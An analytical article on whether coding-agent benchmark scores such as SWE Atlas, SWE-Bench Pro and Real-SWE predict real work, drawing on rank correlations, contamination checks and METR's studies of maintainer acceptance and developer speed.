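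Passing refactorings share more of their added lines with the reference than the third to a half that the paper concludes. If two solutions have the same length and a Jaccard similarity of *J*, the fraction of lines they share is 2*J*/(1 + *J*), so a similarity of 0.35 means that about 52% of the lines are the same, and 0.51 means about 68%. This overlap isn't good evidence of memorization, because a refactoring mostly moves existing lines and the instruction often specifies the new names, but it isn't good evidence against memorization either. The test-writing results are more reassuring, since only about 15–20% of the lines match.

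The same method doesn't work for the questions, which have free-text answers. Their experts' reference answers are also public, on the page for Scale AI's *SWE-Atlas QnA* dataset. Mercor tested for an advantage on the public questions by writing 50 new ones and keeping them private. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* gives these results:

| Model | 124 public questions | 50 new questions | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
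| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.3% | 44.7% | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9% | 43.3% | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.3% | 40.0% | 10.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43.3% | 38.0% | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.5% | 36.7% | 16.8 |

All five models did worse on the new questions, which may simply be harder. DeepSeek went from first of the five to last, and may have had the public questions, or very similar material, in its training data. With 50 questions, the standard error of a score near 37% could be as large as 7 points, so some of the difference may be luck. Mercor also has a commercial reason to show that private, expert-written tasks are worth having.

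### What the suite leaves out, and who sells it

Every SWE Atlas task consists of a single request, so the agent can't ask what the user meant or revise its first draft after a review, although much software work involves both. The paper lists this as a limitation and leaves longer exchanges to future work. It also says that the suite omits important areas, such as running live systems, networking and most security work, and that model developers may tune their models to the rubrics. Because an LLM judge can be biased, the paper recommends comparing only scores from the same version of the judge.

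The public code remains a contamination risk, although its repositories have the same kind of restrictive licence as SWE-Bench Pro's. Scale Labs says that a model can appear on its leaderboards only the first time its developer encounters the prompts. That rule can't offer much protection when anyone can download the questions.

Scale AI also has a financial interest in the results. Siegel's article on the finished suite ends by offering to match customers with experts who can help them overcome a "data bottleneck". When the article came out in May 2026, the leading systems failed more than half of the tasks, according to rubrics written by experts, and such results help Scale AI advertise the experts it supplies. This doesn't make the scores wrong, and Scale AI has released the tasks, the harness and the judge's instructions so that others can check them. Artificial Analysis and Mercor have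 used only the questions, and the leaderboard scores for test writing and refactoring are Scale AI's own.

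## What the scores predict

A team that wants an agent for refactoring may find only scores for answering questions about code. Those scores are useful to the team only if systems that are good at one kind of work tend to be good at the other. SWE Atlas ran the same systems on three workflows, so its results offer some evidence on whether this is true.

### Do the same systems do well on every workflow?

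The May 2026 scores in *SWE Atlas* give these ranks for the six systems that ran in their makers' own harnesses:

| System | Questions | Test writing | Refactoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two of these columns agree. It is 1 if the order is the same, around 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For *n* systems without ties, where $d_i$ is the difference between a system's two ranks,

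$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

For questions and test writing, the differences in rank are 0, 1, 1, 2, 0 and 0. Their squares add up to 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/210, or 0.83. For questions and refactoring, every system moves by one place, which also gives 0.83. For test writing and refactoring, the squares add up to 8 and the correlation is 0.77. At least 12 of the 15 pairs of systems are in the same order in any two of the workflows.

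Six systems is a very small sample. If they were ranked at random, 21 of the 720 possible orders (2.9%) would give a correlation of 0.83 or higher, and 37 (5.1%) would give 0.77 or higher. Small differences in score can also change the correlation considerably. Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.3 Codex by 0.7 points on the questions, and if that result had gone the other way, the correlation with test writing would have been 0.94. Five of the six systems also come from two companies, so the six aren't fully independent.

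Gemini 3 Flash, which ran only in the simple mini-SWE-agent harness, doesn't fit the pattern. It scored 8.2% on questions, 30.3% on test writing and 10.0% on refactoring. In the same harness, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 had similar test-writing scores (29.8% and 28.7%), but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 34.0% on refactoring, and GLM-5 scored more than twice as high as Flash on both questions and refactoring. A team that used test-writing scores to choose a model for refactoring would have overestimated Flash.

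Across all eight models in mini-SWE-agent, test-writing scores correlate at 0.71 with both question and refactoring scores. Without Flash, the correlations rise to 0.93 for questions and 0.96 for refactoring. Flash therefore accounts for most of the mismatch between test writing and the other workflows, but nobody could have identified it as the exception from its test-writing score alone.

### One general ability or many separate skills

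The evidence for a general ability comes from far more data than SWE Atlas has. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other areas, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, this means that two benchmarks put about 77% of pairs of models in the same order. The median correlation was only slightly higher for benchmarks in the same category (0.79) than for benchmarks in different ones (0.68), so a mathematics score predicts a coding score almost as well as another coding score does.

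Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the same question. This method finds weighted sums of the scores that capture as much of the variation as possible. The first sum captured about half of the variation, and its largest weights, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, were positive. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, similarly found that all 28 correlations between eight benchmarks were positive.

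Much of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. A 2025 model will beat a 2019 model on almost any test, and Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a long period therefore show higher correlations. But a team usually chooses between a few recent models of similar quality. Among the top three systems by overall score in the SWE Atlas table (GPT-5.4, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.3 Codex), the three correlations fall to 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. Three systems are far too few to establish a pattern, but the drop illustrates how agreement can disappear among similar models.

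Scale AI disagrees. *SWE Atlas* argues that focusing heavily on bug fixes and new features could produce agents that are excellent "patchers" but poor "engineers", able to fix a fault but not to keep a codebase in good condition. The best support for this view comes from training experiments. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) reports that further training that raises a model's SWE-bench score doesn't consistently improve its performance on other code tasks, even in the same repository.

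There is also evidence that short coding problems and agentic work have little in common. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) compared the benchmark scores of ten checkpoints (versions of models saved before their final training) with how well the models later did as agents on SWE-bench Verified. The correlation was −0.39 for HumanEval and 0.09 for MBPP, but 0.83 for RepoBench, in which a model completes code using other files in the repository. With only ten checkpoints, HumanEval's negative correlation could easily be due to chance, but its true correlation is very unlikely to be as high as RepoBench's.

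Coding scores may predict performance on work that requires judgment less well than they predict performance on other coding tasks. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models continued to improve quickly on tasks with checkable answers but were weaker at tasks requiring judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

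Correlations alone can't settle this dispute, because the two possible worlds Epoch AI describes would produce nearly the same benchmark data. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the skills are separate, but companies work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent world in its second component, which was only borderline significant and mostly separates Claude models from the rest. Claude models did well on agentic tasks relative to their general level, and badly on vision and advanced mathematics.

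The evidence so far suggests that software engineering skills overlap only partly. When Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a model on refactoring, its issue-resolution score also rose, but by much less, so some of the skill transferred but most of it didn't. Researchers also disagree about the number of underlying abilities. *ADELE technical blog* cites one 2023 study that found three and another that found one. A team can use a general score to rule out models that are far behind, but it is a poor basis for choosing among the top few, especially if one company has trained its model heavily on the kind of task in the benchmark.

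### Why a ranking can transfer when a success rate doesn't

A rank correlation depends only on the models' order, so it doesn't show whether their scores rise or fall. If every model's score halved on a new set of tasks, the correlation between the old and new scores would still be 1.

A simple model of difficulty shows how this works. Suppose each model has an ability $\theta$, each set of tasks has a difficulty $b$, and

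$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

Making the tasks harder then divides every model's odds of success by the same number. Suppose three models succeed on 90%, 80% and 60% of a benchmark's tasks, which are odds of 9, 4 and 1.5. If a company's own tasks are hard enough to divide the odds by 9, the success rates fall to 50%, 31% and 14%. The order is unchanged, but a team that expected 90% from the top model gets 50%. The gap between the top two also grows from 10 points to 19, so the differences between scores don't carry over either.

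The ranking also becomes unreliable if the change affects some models more than others. For example, one model may have seen the public tasks in training, and another may be unusually bad at the company's programming language. A ranking is of little use to a team once the benchmark is saturated.

To predict an absolute success rate, a team would need to know how the difficulty of the benchmark's tasks compares with that of its own work. Benchmarks rarely report how difficult their tasks are. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (2026) reviewed seven benchmarks and found that only two did.

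### Would maintainers accept changes that pass the tests?

Even on the benchmark's own tasks, a project wouldn't necessarily use a change that passes. METR (2026) tested this by asking four maintainers of three projects from SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 patches by AI agents for 95 tasks. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub as they would a normal contribution, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it, and either accepted it or asked for changes.

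Maintainers don't always agree with each other, or with decisions they made years ago. To measure this, METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had all accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the adjusted test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Even after allowing for their inconsistency, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

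The 68% is based on 47 patches, so its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%. The adjusted rate of 50% in the example could therefore be anywhere from 43% to 63%, and METR's intervals don't include this uncertainty. The gap doesn't depend entirely on the strictness of a final decision, because METR got similar results when it counted a patch as good enough if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable.

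The maintainers gave three main kinds of reason for rejecting a passing patch:

- **Code quality:** the patch was too long, for example, or ignored the project's standards.
- **Damage elsewhere:** it fixed the issue but broke other code.
- **Core functionality:** it didn't really fix the issue, despite passing the tests.

Test scores did not reflect some differences between models. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 tasks and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but METR judged GPT-5's code quality to be substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. Most of the improvement from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was also in code quality.

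The comparison put the agents at an important disadvantage because each had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and revise the patch. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems and doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. But METR also told maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the agents. The reviewers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, and they may have recognized some of the old human patches.

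Acceptance rates also seemed to improve 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this result is weak. It was significant only at the 10% level and mostly disappeared when METR looked only at models that were the best available when released. Newer models could also differ in code quality, so the study is better evidence that tests miss a lot than of how often a maintainer would reject a patch today.

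### Do better scores mean faster developers?

A patch that needs changes can still save time, and an acceptable one can waste time if checking it takes longer than writing it. Suppose a developer would need *T* minutes to make a change alone and *R* minutes to review an agent's version. If the review finds the patch acceptable with probability *a*, and the developer otherwise starts again, the expected time with the agent is

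$$R+(1-a)T$$

This is less than *T* only if *a* is greater than *R*/*T*. With an acceptance rate of 40% and a 15-minute review, a change that would take an hour by hand takes 51 minutes on average, a saving of 15%. A change that would take 20 minutes by hand takes 27, or 35% longer. (The formula leaves out the time needed to write the request, and it assumes that a rejected patch is useless.)

The same agent can speed up one developer and slow down another who knows the code well. In METR's first experiment on this, in early 2025, experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. Tasks where AI was allowed took 19% longer (95% interval 2% to 39%), even though the best models at the time could already resolve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

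In a February 2026 update, METR reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks with AI took 18% less time for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first study (95% interval: 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the 47 new developers (15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and 30–50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who switched to other work while an agent was running found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR thought AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before,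 but the experiment couldn't show by how much.

METR's later estimates use other methods, each with its own problems. One analysis had a language model read 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions by seven of METR's technical staff and estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5× to 13×. In a METR survey published in May 2026, 349 technical workers reported a median speed-up of 3×, but only a 1.4× to 2× increase in the value of their work. AI makes some tasks so quick that people do them even when they aren't worth much, such as building an interactive dashboard that a project hardly needs. People's impressions of their own speed can also be badly wrong. In the first experiment, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their speed by about 40 percentage points.

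METR's most recent figure is for a company rather than individual developers. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with estimates ranging from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on the analysis (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). This figure doesn't measure how much time an agent would save a team on a typical change.

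Review can also limit what a company gains from faster coding. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, comparing those that had just started using the tools with those that hadn't yet. Agents made coding more productive, but the firms' software output didn't rise to match. Reviews took longer and attracted more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

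No benchmark score in these studies directly predicts a speed-up. A higher score should raise *a*, but the time saved also depends on how long reviews take and whether the developer would have done the task without AI.

### Results on private code

Most companies' code isn't public, so models are less likely to have seen it in training. SWE-Bench Pro's private part, with 276 tasks from startups, is one of the few tests of how scores carry over to such code. In the first results that Deng and colleagues published, Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 both did worse on the private tasks, and their order reversed. Later figures from Scale AI's leaderboards, relayed in 2026 by the software vendor Morph, show how much the size of the drop varies:

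| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks | Share of the public score kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 23.1% | 14.9% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% | 23.4% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 91% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 84% |

A team can't predict how a model will do on the team's code by taking a fixed percentage off the model's public score. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led both the public and private leaderboards for Deng and colleagues' benchmark in October 2026. But in an earlier set of results, GPT-5.4 came first on the public tasks and third on the private ones, and Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were six points apart on the public tasks and almost 24 apart on the private ones. With 276 private tasks, each private score has a margin of error of up to about six points, which is too small to explain the private gap between the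 two Opus models.

The drop could reflect harder or less familiar code, broken private tasks, which OpenAI's audit didn't cover, or differences in the test setup. GPT-5's public score in the 2025 results discussed at the start was almost twice the 23.1% in the table, while its private score was nearly the same in both. That would make sense if Scale AI had improved the setup for the public tasks only.

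Specific Labs went further with Real-SWE in September 2026 and used only private code that it had licensed from companies. One task begins with a complaint that every invoice from a billing service is going out without tax. Each business on the platform handles tax differently, and some customers are exempt. The agent has to work out the right tax, sometimes by asking an outside tax service, and later report each paid invoice to that service. These are the results for all eight systems:

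| Model | Harness | Resolved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex CLI | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini CLI | 31.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | Claude Code | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | Grok Build | 23.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Muse Code | 23.8% |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi Code | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex CLI | 16.2% |

The benchmark has only ten tasks, and each system attempted each task eight times. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 31 of its 80 runs (38.8%), four more than Astra. The Wilson interval for Fable's success rate is 29% to 50% if the runs count as 80 separate observations and 16% to 68% if they count as ten. The order of the top few systems could therefore easily change with ten different tasks.

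Specific Labs licenses private code, and low scores help show that such code is worth testing on. Outsiders also can't inspect private tasks for the flaws that OpenAI found in public ones. Specific Labs says that an agent can find every behaviour its graders check, either in the request or with a reasonable search, but readers can't verify this.

Real-SWE has four models in common with ExpertCrowd-SWE, whose tasks use public codebases. Of the four, Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked third and Grok 4.6 last on both benchmarks. Astra beat Fable 5.1 by 17 points on ExpertCrowd-SWE but lost to it by 5 on Real-SWE. The rank correlation is 0.8 even though the top model differs between the two benchmarks.

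### Checking a public score on a team's own work

The most direct way for a team to find out what a score means for it is to repeat some of its past work, using METR's maintainer study as a template.

1. Choose about 40 finished changes that represent the work the team wants to hand over. If the code is public, use changes from after the models' training.
2. Restore the code to its state before each change and remove the later history. Use the original request, adding only facts that the developer learned from colleagues and the agent couldn't discover.
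3. Run each agent in the harness the team would actually use, with the same limits on time and cost.
4. Run the tests. Then remove anything that shows who wrote each patch, and mix in the original human changes.
5. Have developers who didn't write the originals accept or reject each patch, give the main reason, and record how long the review took. They should also estimate how long the change would have taken them by hand.

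Here are invented results for two agents:

| | Public score | Passed the team's tests | Accepted by reviewers | Accepted, relative to humans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent A | 80% | 30 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 50% |
| Agent B | 74% | 29 of 40 | 22 of 40 | 69% |
| Original human changes | – | 40 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 100% |

Agent A's public score is close to its result on the team's tests, but reviewers accepted only 40% of its patches. The Wilson interval for that rate is 26% to 55%, so even this small check rules out an acceptance rate near 80% on the team's tasks.

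The check is less conclusive about which agent is better. Suppose reviewers accepted only B's patch on nine tasks and only A's on three, and made the same decision about both patches on the rest. If the agents were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 15% of the time. The team could add more tasks, or choose B for now and keep recording the reviews of real changes. The team can use the review times and estimates from step 5 directly in the formula for expected time, separately for small and large changes, since an agent may save time only on the large ones.

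The same approach works for other kinds of work. For codebase questions, a team can take old questions from its chat history and have the people who found the answers write the criteria. For documentation, it can pick past changes that made a page wrong and check whether the agent finds and corrects that page.
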